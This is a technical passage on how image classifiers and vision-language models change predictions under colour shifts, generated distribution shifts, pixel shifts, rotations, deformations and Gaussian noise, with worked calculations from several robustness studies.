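| Network | Accuracy on originals | Flip rate, all hue shifts | Flip rate, hue shifts up to 30° | Flip rate, all saturation changes | Accuracy lost, all hue shifts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 56.9% | 28.2% | 25.4% | 23.5 |
| ResNet18 | 69.7% | 34.1% | 15.3% | 12.6% | 14.9 |
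| VGG16 | 71.6% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 11.7% | 16.4 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.1% | 24.1% | 10.3% | 5.4% | 11.0 |
| ResNet50 | 80.3% | 20.0% | 9.0% | 5.0% | 9.0 |

For every network, the flip rate under hue shifts is more than twice the loss of accuracy. In their summary, Mertens and colleagues give this loss as a share of the original accuracy. For AlexNet the share is 23.5/56.6, or 41.5%, which a reader could easily mistake for a flip rate.

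The gap between flip rate and lost accuracy comes mostly from pictures that the network had already labelled wrongly. AlexNet kept its label for 52.8% of the pictures it originally got right and 30.5% of those it got wrong. Given the accuracies, these shares mean that, averaged over the hue shifts, 26.7% of all pictures went from right to wrong, 3.2% from wrong to right, and 27.0% from one wrong label to another. Nearly half of AlexNet's changed predictions were therefore from one wrong label to another and had no effect on accuracy. For ResNet50, the corresponding figures for these three changes are 11.5%, 2.5% and 6.0%.

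Mertens and colleagues say it is unclear why correct predictions are more stable. One likely reason is that a network often makes mistakes on pictures where several labels have similar scores, so a small change is enough to give a different label the highest score.

The new label was often not the original runner-up. Mertens and colleagues recorded where the network had ranked each new label for the original picture, counting the top label as 0. For AlexNet, the average rank was 58.5 over all hue shifts and 10.9 for shifts of up to 30°. The standard deviations are much larger than the averages, so a minority of labels from far down the ranking probably raises both averages substantially.

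AlexNet's curve rises roughly linearly as the hue shifts, then levels off at about 80° in either direction. Its average flip rate over all shifts larger than 30° is 63%, so on average more than a third of the pictures keep their label even when the colours are badly wrong. Mertens and colleagues attribute the curve's symmetry to hue being an angle. That makes a shift of 350° the same as one of −10°, but not the same as one of +10°. A shift of +60° turns red into yellow, for example, while −60° turns it into magenta. The symmetry must therefore come from the network and the pictures.

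Some label changes under a large hue rotation are reasonable. ImageNet has separate labels for lemons and Granny Smith apples, and a 60° rotation turns a yellow lemon green. Mertens and colleagues agree that a classifier should not ignore colour completely. Label changes under rotations of up to 30° are therefore better evidence of a defect, and even in that range AlexNet changes more than one label in four.

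#### Hue compared with saturation

All five networks have lower flip rates under saturation changes than under hue shifts, and Mertens and colleagues conclude that saturation matters less. But these rates are averages that depend on the settings they chose. The hue shifts cover the whole colour circle, while many of the saturation settings are close to the original. Removing colour completely reduced the accuracy of AlexNet and VGG16 nearly as much as hue shifts did on average. AlexNet lost 40.2% of its original accuracy without colour and 41.5% under hue shifts, while VGG16 lost 18.8% and 22.9%.

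#### Size, training data and architecture

Mertens and colleagues also conclude that larger networks are less sensitive to colour, but size measured by number of weights does not explain the flip rates in the table well. VGG16 has 138 million weights and ResNet18 about 12 million, yet both have a flip rate of 34.1% under hue shifts. Accuracy on the original pictures fits better, since no network in the table has a higher flip rate under hue shifts than a less accurate one. *Impact of Colour Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which altered the red, green and blue channels directly and measured accuracy, also found that AlexNet did worst and the ResNets best.

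Their claim that training data has little or no effect holds for AlexNet but not for ResNet50. Versions of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, on a stylised copy of ImageNet and on pictures of places all have flip rates of 55% to 57% under hue shifts. For ResNet50, training on the stylised copy instead of the original raises the flip rate from 20% to 37%. That version is also much less accurate on ordinary photographs, which may explain part of the difference.

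When Mertens and colleagues continued training AlexNet on pictures with random hue and saturation changes, its flip rate under hue shifts fell from 57% to 38%, while its accuracy on the original pictures stayed at about 56.5%. Two networks with the same architecture and accuracy can therefore have very different prediction-change curves. Changing the architecture can also help. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) describes layers that apply their filters at several hue rotations, and reports better accuracy under hue shifts on all the datasets it tested.

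### Continuous shifts and changing rankings

Adding noise or rotating hues takes a simple formula, but no such formula turns a photograph of a dog into a convincing photograph of the same dog in heavy snow. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, therefore generated their pictures with Stable Diffusion, a model that starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture matching a text description. They trained a small set of changes to the model's weights, called a LoRA adapter, to represent the difference between "a picture of a dog" and "a picture of a dog in heavy snow". If θ stands for the original weights and θ_LoRA for the changes, the model uses

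$$\theta^*=\theta+s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}.$$

The scale s acts as the intensity. At s = 0 the model produces the ordinary picture, and larger values add more snow. Dünkel and colleagues start each series from the same random noise and leave the adapter off for the first quarter of the steps, when the layout forms. As a result, the dog mostly stays in place as the snow increases.

They trained a separate adapter for each combination of 100 ImageNet labels and 14 shifts. Six of the shifts are kinds of weather or airborne dust, and eight are styles, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo. After an automatic filter removed pictures that no longer showed the right object, 32,028 pictures remained at each of six scales from 0 to 2.5. They measured the accuracy of more than 40 classifiers but did not measure changes in their predictions.

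The classifiers' ranking depended on the type of shift and its intensity. Under the cartoon shift, the ranking stayed the same at every scale. Under the painting shift, a standard vision transformer (ViT) lost less accuracy than the other architectures at a low scale but more at high scales. Dünkel and colleagues also found changes in ranking when they applied ImageNet-C's contrast corruption at seven intensities, so the effect is not limited to generated images.

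Dünkel and colleagues also recorded each picture's failure point, the lowest scale at which the classifier gets it wrong. Failures accumulated gradually under snow, but many occurred at around s = 1.5 under the cartoon shift. They suggest that classifiers may start using the label "comic book", one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

#### A worked example of crossing curves

Two classifiers from the benchmark show what a single average can hide. DeiT3-small is a transformer trained on ImageNet, while CLIP ViT-B/16 learned to match pictures with captions. Their accuracies, averaged over the 14 shifts, are:

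| Scale s | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3-small | 92% | 92% | 91% | 88% | 84% | 77% | 87% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87% | 88% | 88% | 87% | 86% | 81% | 86% |

DeiT3-small has a higher average than CLIP but is less accurate at the two highest scales. The curves cross between s = 1.5 and s = 2. If the benchmark had started at s = 1, the averages would have been 85.0% for DeiT3-small and 85.5% for CLIP, reversing the ranking.

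The choice between DeiT3-small and CLIP depends on how often strong shifts will occur. Suppose a share q of the pictures has a shift of 2.5 and the rest have none. DeiT3-small then has an expected accuracy of 92 − 15q per cent, and CLIP has 87 − 6q. CLIP is better only if q exceeds 5/9, or about 56%. For a camera in a place with heavy snow on one day in ten, DeiT3-small would be better, even though it loses much more accuracy in snow.

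Dünkel and colleagues' two summary scores also rank this pair differently. Both scores are relative to AlexNet, and lower is better. DeiT3-small scores slightly better on total error (0.400, against 0.420 for CLIP), but CLIP scores much better on the error that the shifts add (0.230, against 0.747 for DeiT3-small). The rankings differ because CLIP makes more errors before the shifts, but the shifts add fewer.

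The comparison may favour CLIP somewhat at high scales. The filter that removed unrecognizable pictures partly used CLIP models to detect whether the object was still there, so it may have kept pictures that are easy for CLIP to classify.

Even where the accuracy curves cross, the prediction-change curves may not. At s = 2.5, the limits derived earlier from accuracy put DeiT3-small's flip rate between 15% and 31% and CLIP's between 6% and 32%, so either model could have the higher rate.

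### Fitting a formula to a noise curve

Levene and Harris's robustness curves, which the earlier discussion of summary scores introduced, show squared error under Gaussian noise. For a noise level σ, Levene and Harris repeatedly add noise to the test inputs and compute the network's mean squared error each time. Their robustness measure is the smallest limit θ that the error stays within in at least 95% of the draws:

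$$\rho(\sigma)=\min\left\{\theta:\ \mathbb{P}\left(\mathrm{MSE}_\sigma\le\theta\right)\ge 0.95\right\}.$$

Each curve shows ρ divided by the error without noise, so it starts at 1, and a value of 2 means the error has doubled. Noise levels are multiples of each input's standard deviation, so a level of 0.1 is a tenth of that standard deviation, not a tenth of the range from dark to bright.

The Gompertz function that they fit to each curve is

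$$f(\sigma)=d+(a-d)\,\exp\!\big(-\exp(-b(\sigma-c))\big).$$

The curve rises from a lower level d to an upper level a. The parameter b sets how steeply it rises, and c is the noise level at which it is steepest. At that point the curve has completed 1/e, or about 37%, of its rise, so most of the rise happens as the curve flattens.

For a handwritten digit classifier with noise added to every pixel, the fit gives a = 31.3, b = 4.54, c = 0.40 and d = 0.56. The error doubles at σ = 0.15 and is about 12 times its starting value at σ = 0.40. When Levene and Harris gave each pixel a one in four chance of receiving noise, the error did not double until σ = 0.46.

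The formula explains more than 99% of the variation in each of the five networks' curves, but it can still fit poorly at one end. At σ = 0 the digit network's curve must equal 1 by definition, but the fitted function gives 0.63. This is a large discrepancy in the region that matters most for detecting early signs of instability. The upper level, a, can also be misleading. For the network that predicts cancer deaths, a is 242, but the fitted error is only about 94 times its starting value at σ = 1, the strongest noise that Levene and Harris tested, so the rise from 94 to 242 is extrapolated.

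Squared error also doesn't determine the flip rate. For classifiers, Levene and Harris use the Brier score, which is half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, where the true label has probability 1 and all others 0. The digit network starts at 0.0137, so its upper level corresponds to a score of about 0.43. Networks that behave very differently could score close to this. One that gave every digit a probability of one tenth would score 0.45, and one that was completely confident about every picture but wrong about 43% of them would score 0.43.

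### When corruption turns wrong answers into right ones

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 13 such models 849 multiple-choice questions under 19 corruptions at five severities, and recorded changed answers and accuracy. The models changed the answer they had given on the clean picture in 20% to 29% of cases. These flip rates are probably higher than on ordinary questions, because Sui and colleagues chose questions whose answers varied under corruption.

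Across all models and corruptions, the average flip rate was about 24%. This includes the 12.0% of answers that went from right to wrong and the 4.8% that went from wrong to right. The remaining 7% changed from one wrong option to another. Accuracy therefore fell by 7.2 points, the difference between the first two groups.

Sui and colleagues tracked the effect of severity with a score based on confidence. The score rises when a model becomes more confident in right answers or less confident in wrong ones. It penalises a model for becoming more certain while its calibration worsens, or less certain while its calibration improves. As severity increased, the score became more negative for questions the model had originally answered correctly and more positive for those it had answered wrongly, though the gains were smaller than the losses. Answers that stayed wrong scored slightly below zero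 when averaged over all severities, so the gains came from answers that became right.

Random guessing would also produce this pattern, which Sui and colleagues interpret as instability. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and then the images are corrupted so heavily that the model picks options at random. On average, it keeps 15 of its 60 right answers and gets 10 of the other 40 right by luck. A tester who looked only at the questions it first got wrong would see an improvement from 0 to 10, even though the model no longer uses the images.

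### Reading the shape of a curve

If a curve rises steeply near zero, as AlexNet's does for hue, many pictures lie close to a decision boundary in the directions the transformation moves them.

A sudden rise at a higher intensity, like that in cartoon failures around s = 1.5, shows that many pictures share a threshold. When the rise is gradual, predictions for individual pictures can still change suddenly, each at a different intensity. The failure points of individual pictures can distinguish these cases.

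Where the curve levels off, strengthening the alteration has little net effect on how many labels stay the same. The height of this plateau helps explain why. Under hue rotation, AlexNet still keeps its label for more than a third of the pictures, which suggests that it can recognize many objects without their usual colours. A plateau near the rate expected from guessing would suggest that the classifier no longer gets useful information from the picture.

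A tester can't tell from a curve's shape alone why the labels changed. Dodge and Karam suggested that blur harms networks by removing the textures they rely on, but a network that relied on thin outlines could produce the same curve. Hue rotation changes brightness as well as colour, and Dünkel and colleagues warn that their generated shifts may introduce unintended changes. To identify the cause, a tester has to vary one factor at a time, for instance by rotating the hue while keeping each pixel's grey value fixed. The new labels can also help. If the classifier labels many cartoon pictures "comic book", it is probably responding to the drawing style and may still be able to recognize the object.

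## What the curves show under shifts and rotations

Unlike noise, blur or a change of hue, a shift of a few pixels moves an object without changing how it looks, so the label should rarely change. Convolution also gave network designers reason to expect stable predictions under shifts, because it treats every position in an image alike.

### Why a stride breaks the symmetry

If the picture moves one pixel to the right, a convolutional layer's outputs also move one pixel to the right and otherwise stay the same. Many networks then average each set of outputs over the whole picture (global average pooling), and this average doesn't depend on where the outputs are. Apart from edge effects, such a network would compute the same scores before and after any shift.

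Most networks, however, save computation by keeping only some of the outputs, at a regular spacing called the stride. Suppose the outputs along one row are 0, 1, 0, 1. A layer with a stride of two keeps the first and third values, which are both 0. If the row moves one step and the last value wraps round to the front, the row becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, and the layer keeps two 1s. The average of the kept values changes from 0 to 1, although the pattern has only moved.

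A shift of two steps would have changed nothing, because two is a multiple of the stride. But strides in successive layers multiply. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) put the combined stride of the InceptionResNetV2 network at 60 in each direction, so they expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

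In this kind of error, called aliasing, a pattern too fine for the sampling turns into a false, coarser one. The sampling theorem requires at least two samples per cycle of the finest pattern, and the layer in the example took only one. Blurring the row before sampling prevents this. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, both versions of the row become 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, so their samples are the same.

Blurring doesn't guarantee stability in a whole network, because later layers can create fine patterns again. Azulay and Weiss illustrate this with a single bright value that moves one step to the left:

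| Step | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Original row | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Blurred with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 |
| Every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 (sum 8) | 1, 6, 1, 0 (sum 8) |
| Subtract 5, then apply ReLU | 0, 0, 0, 0 (sum 0) | 0, 1, 0, 0 (sum 1) |

The sums agree until the last step, where the bright value disappears from one version and survives in the other. (Azulay and Weiss print 6 for the final sum, which leaves out the subtraction, but the conclusion is the same.)

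### The first one-pixel measurements

Azulay and Weiss measured how often this happens in practice. They ran six networks of the mid-2010s on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and altered each photograph by a single pixel in one of four ways:

- crop: cut a random square from the photograph, resize it, then move the square by one pixel diagonally
- black background: shrink the photograph to about 100 pixels, place it on a black canvas, then move it by one pixel
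- filled background: do the same, but fill the canvas with colours blended from the photograph
- size: leave the small photograph in place and enlarge it by one pixel

They recorded the flip rate at an intensity of one pixel, meaning the share of photographs whose label changed. They also recorded the average change in the probability of the original top label, in case labels changed only because the top labels were nearly tied.

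The flip rate approached 30% in the worst cases. For one version of ResNet50, it was 6% with cropping and 20% on a black background. On the black background, the average change in probability was 0.086, too large for near-ties to be the main explanation, especially since it includes the 80% of photographs that kept their label. A second version of ResNet50, from a different software library, had flip rates of 14% and 29% in the same two tests. With 1,000 photographs, the standard error is below 1.5 points, so sampling error can't explain these gaps. The two versions share an architecture, so stride alone doesn't determine the flip rate.

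Training explains much of the rest. Networks usually train on random crops, so they see many shifted copies of each picture, but Azulay and Weiss found that this teaches stability mainly for pictures like those in the training set. Nearly all of ImageNet's Tibetan terriers, for example, are centred close-ups. A one-pixel change altered the label about 10% of the time when the photograph filled most of the canvas, compared with about 30% for the more modern networks when the photograph was only 100 pixels across. Even with ordinary crops, the rate of label changes was close to zero for photographs that resembled the training pictures and close to 30% for the most unusual ones.

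Networks with added blur still changed about 15% of their labels on small embedded photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, a network without strides was completely stable and about as accurate as one with them. But networks without strides require too much computation to be practical for large pictures.

### Cyclic and realistic shifts

Later designs achieve perfect stability under cyclic shifts, in which the pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other. When a camera turns slightly, however, one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new column enters. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss simulated this by moving a crop of 224 by 224 pixels within pictures of 256 by 256. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures in which the object stays inside every crop, so the right label can't change.

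Shifman and Weiss's main result is that a realistic one-pixel shift can significantly change how models trained on very large datasets represent about 40% of pictures. Two such models are open-CLIP, trained on two billion picture-caption pairs, and DINOv2, trained on a large collection without labels. They took the model's feature vector for each picture and found the most similar of about 1,300 other pictures of the same class. They counted a change if any one-pixel shift led to a different match. This test is severe because two matches can be almost equally close and swap places after a tiny change in the vector. When the same method is applied to predicted labels instead of matches, the figure for DINOv2 is 6.5%.

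### Average and worst case over the same shifts

Shifman and Weiss use two measures. Let T(x, Δ) be the picture x after a shift Δ from an allowed set, such as all shifts of up to one pixel. Then

$$\text{consistency}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\Delta}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[f(x)=f(T(x,\Delta))\big]\Big],$$

$$\text{adversarial robustness to shifts}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{1}\big[f(x)=f(T(x,\Delta))\big]\Big].$$

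Consistency is again one minus the flip rate. In the second measure, an adversary chooses the shift separately for each picture, so a picture counts as consistent only if its label stays the same under every allowed shift. Both measures compare the new label with the classifier's original prediction, even if that prediction was wrong.

Adversarial robustness can never exceed consistency. Let qₓ be the share of allowed shifts that change the label of picture x. The picture contributes 1 − qₓ to consistency. It contributes 1 to adversarial robustness if qₓ = 0 and 0 otherwise, which is never more than 1 − qₓ. For example, if one of eight allowed shifts changes the label, the picture contributes 7/8 to consistency and 0 to adversarial robustness. Both measures are averages over pictures, so the inequality holds for them too.

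The table shows both measures for labels as percentages. AFC is a convolutional network designed to be invariant to cyclic shifts, and ConvNeXt-L is a large convolutional network trained in the usual way.

| Classifier | Consistency, up to 1 pixel | Adversarial robustness, up to 1 pixel | Consistency, up to 9 pixels | Adversarial robustness, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open-CLIP | 94.4 | 85.4 | 90.5 | 65.3 |
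| ResNet50 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 91.6 | 69.8 |
| DINOv2 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 95.9 | 84.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9 | 94.4 | 96.3 | 85.7 |
| AFC | 99.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 | 87.7 |

When the maximum shift increases from one pixel to nine, ResNet50's average consistency falls by only 3 points, so its curve is almost flat, but its adversarial robustness falls by 17 points. Robustness falls more because an adversary can choose from 360 shifts at nine pixels, compared with eight at one pixel, and needs only one that works.

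Still, the five classifiers rank in the same order on both measures at both ranges. One reason is that the changes are concentrated in a minority of pictures. For ResNet50, 5.5% of random one-pixel shifts change the label, and 13.5% of pictures have at least one shift that does. If the tester draws all allowed shifts equally often, about 41% of draws for these pictures change the label, so a few draws will usually include one that does.

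The small number of shifts also limits how far adversarial robustness can fall below consistency. With K allowed shifts, a vulnerable picture has qₓ of at least 1/K, so adversarial robustness is at least 1 − K(1 − consistency). For DINOv2 with eight shifts, this lower bound is 81%, and the measured robustness is 93.5%. For 360 shifts, the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. An average is informative about the worst case here because a tester could try every shift, which is infeasible for arbitrary changes to thousands of pixel values.

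### Choosing the crop by its content

Shifman and Weiss's remedy, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, needs no retraining. It works as follows:

1. Give every k-by-k crop of the n-by-n picture a score that depends only on the pixels inside it.
2. Select the crop with the highest score, provided it also beats its eight neighbours.
3. Pass only that crop to the classifier.

If the picture shifts by a pixel, the same crop is usually selected again, so the classifier receives exactly the same input. The score does not have to locate the object. For example, one of the two scoring rules multiplies the crop by a fixed table of random numbers.

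A count of positions gives a lower bound. A crop can sit in N = n − k + 1 positions along each side. Across all versions of the picture shifted by up to Δ pixels there are (N + 2Δ)² different crops, of which (N − 2Δ)² appear in every version. If the highest-scoring crop is one of the shared ones, every version selects it. If it is equally likely to be any of them, then

$$\text{adversarial robustness to shifts}\ \ge\ \left(\frac{N-2\Delta}{N+2\Delta}\right)^2.$$

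For crops of 150 pixels from a picture of 256, N is 107, and the bound for one-pixel shifts is (105/109)², or about 93%. For the smaller pictures and 140-pixel crops used in the experiments, it is 91% at one pixel and 42% at nine. The bound is a probability over pictures, so it gives no guarantee for any particular picture. It also assumes that the winning crop is equally likely to fall anywhere, which is only approximately true for real scoring rules.

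Measured results were better than the bound because a good classifier often gives the same label even when the crop changes. With the better of the two scoring rules, DINOv2's adversarial robustness rose from 93.5% to 98.8% at one pixel and from 84.2% to 89.9% at nine, while its accuracy fell by one to two points. ConvNeXt-L's accuracy fell by about five points, so the loss depends on how well the classifier works on smaller crops.

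### Half-pixel shifts and newer networks

Vision transformers first cut the picture into square patches, which amounts to a convolution with a stride as wide as the patch. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) compared two ways of stabilising XCiT, a transformer that also contains convolutions. Adaptive sampling chooses which outputs to keep by their values, so in the striped row above it could always keep the pair 1, 1, wherever the stripes were. Before each sampling step, the alias-free version removes patterns that are too fine to be sampled correctly, and it limits the new ones that later operations create.

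Michaeli and Soudry measured consistency under random cyclic shifts and worst-case accuracy, the share of pictures that the network labels correctly at all 169 positions of a grid. The results for the larger of their two sizes, in per cent, are:

| Version of XCiT-Small | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Worst-case accuracy, whole pixels | Worst-case accuracy, half pixels |
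|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 81.3 | 78.2 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 81.3 | 81.1 |

When consistency is exactly 100%, the average determines the worst case, and the whole-pixel search does not lower accuracy with adaptive sampling. A half-pixel shift creates new pixel values between the old ones, so the guarantee no longer applies. The original network is slightly more accurate under the half-pixel search than under the whole-pixel search, probably because the half-pixel grid extends only three pixels in each direction instead of six.

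The alias-free version was also the most stable under realistic shifts, although the theory behind its perfect stability covers only cyclic shifts. But it took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the original. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports a smaller improvement from a change that requires less computation. Adding global average pooling to VGG16 reduced its average relative loss of accuracy under shifts from 0.09 to 0.05. Stability under shifts may have another drawback, because a network designed to ignore them can be easier to attack through changes to individual pixel values.

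Large vision-language models have the same weakness. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted images sideways by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels in either direction, with wrapping, and repeated the question each time. On 560 test items, GPT-4o changed 8% of its answers, and 19% of the items had at least one changed answer. The figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash were 7% and 17%. If each of the eight shifts had independently had an 8% chance of changing GPT-4o's answer, about 49% of the items would have been affected, so here too a minority of unstable items accounts for most of the changes.

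Rosenfeld and colleagues also rotated the pictures by 30 degrees to the left and right. GPT-4o again changed 8% of its answers, but only 15% of items were affected at least once. Each item had fewer chances to be affected, with two rotations compared to eight shifts, so the lower figure doesn't show that rotation is safer. The correct answer to some questions, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, may also change after a rotation. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested newer models on handwritten characters, sketches and cartoons, and found rotation consistently harder than a change of scale.

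### Searching over rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, combined rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width. They measured accuracy, not changed predictions, under three kinds of search:

- random: apply one randomly chosen rotation and shift
- worst-of-k: draw k random combinations and keep the one on which the classifier does worst
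- grid: try 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, or 775 combinations in all

Worst-of-k connects the average case with the worst case. Let pₓ be the share of allowed combinations on which the classifier mislabels picture x. The picture survives k independent draws with probability (1 − pₓ)ᵏ, so

$$\text{accuracy under worst-of-}k=\mathbb{E}_x\big[(1-p_x)^k\big].$$

For k = 1, this is ordinary average accuracy. As k grows, it approaches worst-case accuracy over the allowed combinations, because only pictures with pₓ = 0 still count.

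Engstrom and colleagues tested networks with standard training and networks adversarially trained against small L-infinity changes. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Dataset and training | Unaltered | Random | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 98.7% | 88.0% | 51.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
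| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 80.2% | 58.3% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

The standard MNIST network looks stable under random alterations, but the grid search finds an error for nearly three quarters of the digits. On CIFAR-10, ten random draws cut accuracy to 20%. Accuracy would have fallen to 0.7% if every picture had the same chance of an error, so some pictures are much less prone to error than others. Lost content at the edges doesn't explain the errors. When Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on padded pictures, so that nothing left the frame, grid accuracy was only 15%.

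Adversarial training against L-infinity changes gave no general protection against shifts and rotations. On MNIST it made the network much worse under the grid search, lowering grid accuracy from 90% to 34% with shifts alone. On CIFAR-10 the adversarially trained network was slightly better under the grid search but started from a lower accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are largely orthogonal. A shift usually changes an image by far more than the L-infinity limit used in training, so that training does not require the network to keep the same label after a shift.

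#### Why following the gradient fails

Engstrom and colleagues also tried a gradient search over the angle and the two shift distances. On CIFAR-10, 200 steps left accuracy at 63%, while ten random tries cut it to 20%. The loss has many low peaks as the angle and position vary, and the gradient search, which only climbs, gets stuck on one of them.

The angles that cause errors are also scattered. A picture may be labelled correctly at 10 and 20 degrees but wrongly at 15, so the lowest angle that changes its label doesn't mark the start of a continuous range of failures.

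#### Training on random or worst-case alterations

Adding random rotations and shifts to the ImageNet network's training raised its accuracy under random alterations from 63.4% to 68.6%, but its accuracy under the grid search rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%. Average accuracy can therefore improve while worst-case accuracy stays almost the same, even when both tests use the same alterations. Training on the worst of ten alterations raised grid-search accuracy to 52.8%.

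Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, in *Beyond Lp Norms*, viewed training on random transformations more favourably. They applied worst-of-50 searches to 24 transformations, including blur, noise and weather, and found that a ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 21.4% on ImageNet. Training on one random transformation per picture raised this to 50.0%. They searched each transformation separately with 50 tries, while Engstrom and colleagues combined rotation with shifts and made 775, which may explain some of the disagreement. On a ten-class version of ImageNet, a network trained this way on all the transformations had 0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks of 2/255, so its protection against visible transformations did not extend to tiny pixel changes.

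### Smooth deformations

Shifts and rotations move the whole picture rigidly. A smooth deformation, or diffeomorphism, moves neighbouring parts by slightly different amounts, as if someone had printed the picture on rubber and gently stretched it. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, generated random deformations with a typical displacement of about one pixel and defined the relative stability

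$$R_f=\frac{\big\langle\lVert f(\tau x)-f(x)\rVert^2\big\rangle_{x,\tau}}{\big\langle\lVert f(x+\eta)-f(x)\rVert^2\big\rangle_{x,\eta}}.$$

Here f(x) is the network's list of output scores rather than its label, τx is the deformed picture, and η is random noise. The brackets ⟨ ⟩ stand for a typical value, usually the median in Petrini and colleagues' work. They set the length of η to the average L2 norm of the change the deformations make, so the ratio compares responses to changes of the same size. A small R_f means the outputs respond much less to deformations than to noise.

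R_f divides the response to deformations by the response to noise because the numerator alone depends on how strongly the network responds to any change in its input. Suppose a deformation changes one network's scores by 4 (in squared length) and noise changes them by 40, so that R_f = 0.1. Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises these numbers to 400 and 4,000 without changing any label, and R_f is still 0.1. Another network's scores might change by only 1 in both cases. Its numerator is smaller, but its R_f is 1 because it is as sensitive to deformations as to noise.

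Untrained networks have an R_f near 1. After training, modern architectures mostly reached values between 0.01 and 0.1, while simple fully connected networks, which have no convolutions, rose above 1. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, test error ε on unaltered pictures followed

$$\varepsilon\approx 0.2\sqrt{R_f},$$

with a correlation of 0.97 between the logarithms of the two quantities. An R_f of 0.1 corresponds to an error of about 6%, and 0.01 to about 2%. The relation is a fit to one dataset and doesn't prove that lowering R_f would make a network more accurate. It also concerns typical deformations, so it puts no limit on what a search for the worst one would find.

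Neither part of the ratio predicts test error nearly as well by itself. As Petrini and colleagues added training pictures, the networks became more sensitive to noise, while their sensitivity to deformations rose in some cases and fell in others. They suggest that an accurate network's scores have to change steeply near the boundary between classes. If training has made the network insensitive to deformations, it must separate differently labelled pictures that differ mainly by a deformation using the small difference that remains, so its scores must change sharply over that difference. This steepness also makes the scores more sensitive to random noise, so greater sensitivity to noise can accompany better accuracy on unaltered pictures.

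## Why a classifier can withstand random noise and still fail under attack

A classifier may give a photograph the same label after Gaussian noise has covered it in grain, but a different label after an attack has altered it too slightly to see. This is mainly because noise moves the picture a long way but with very little of that movement towards the decision boundary, while an attack moves it straight towards the boundary.

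### Noise near a flat boundary

Suppose the decision boundary near a picture x is flat, as it is for the two-pixel classifier with the boundary 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 3. Let m be the distance from the picture to the boundary, and let u be the direction that leads straight to it, written as a list of n numbers with an L2 norm of 1. An alteration δ changes the label if it carries the picture at least m in that direction:

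$$u_1\delta_1+u_2\delta_2+\dots+u_n\delta_n\ \ge\ m.$$

Gaussian noise adds σzᵢ to the i-th value, where each zᵢ is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution. The squared length of the noise is σ²(z₁² + … + zₙ²), which averages σ²n, so for large n the length is close to σ√n.

The movement towards the boundary is σ(u₁z₁ + … + uₙzₙ). A sum of independent normal variables is also normal, and its variance is the sum of their variances, here σ²(u₁² + … + uₙ²). Since u has length 1, this equals σ². The noise therefore moves the picture towards the boundary by a random amount with standard deviation σ, however many values the picture has. The label changes with probability

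$$C_x(\sigma)=\mathbb{P}(\sigma z\ge m)=\Phi(-m/\sigma),$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. In the two-pixel example the picture (0.5, 0.5) is 0.1 from the boundary, so noise with σ = 0.1 changes its label with probability Φ(−1), or 16%.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values, and √n is about 388. If the photograph is at distance m = 1 from the decision boundary and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.25 in each value, the noise has a length of about 97 but changes the label with probability Φ(−4), about 3 in 100,000. An attack in the direction u, straight toward the boundary, always succeeds once it is slightly longer than 1. Spread evenly over the picture, that attack changes each value by 0.0026, or two thirds of one step in an 8-bit image. The noise typically changes each value by about a hundred times as much.

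The table gives the flip probability for three boundary distances. Each of the last three columns is the prediction-change curve of a single picture.

| Noise level σ | Length of the noise | m = 0.25 | m = 0.5 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39 | 0.6% | 0.00003% | under 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.25 | 97 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 0.5 | 194 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 388 | 40.1% | 30.9% | 15.9% |
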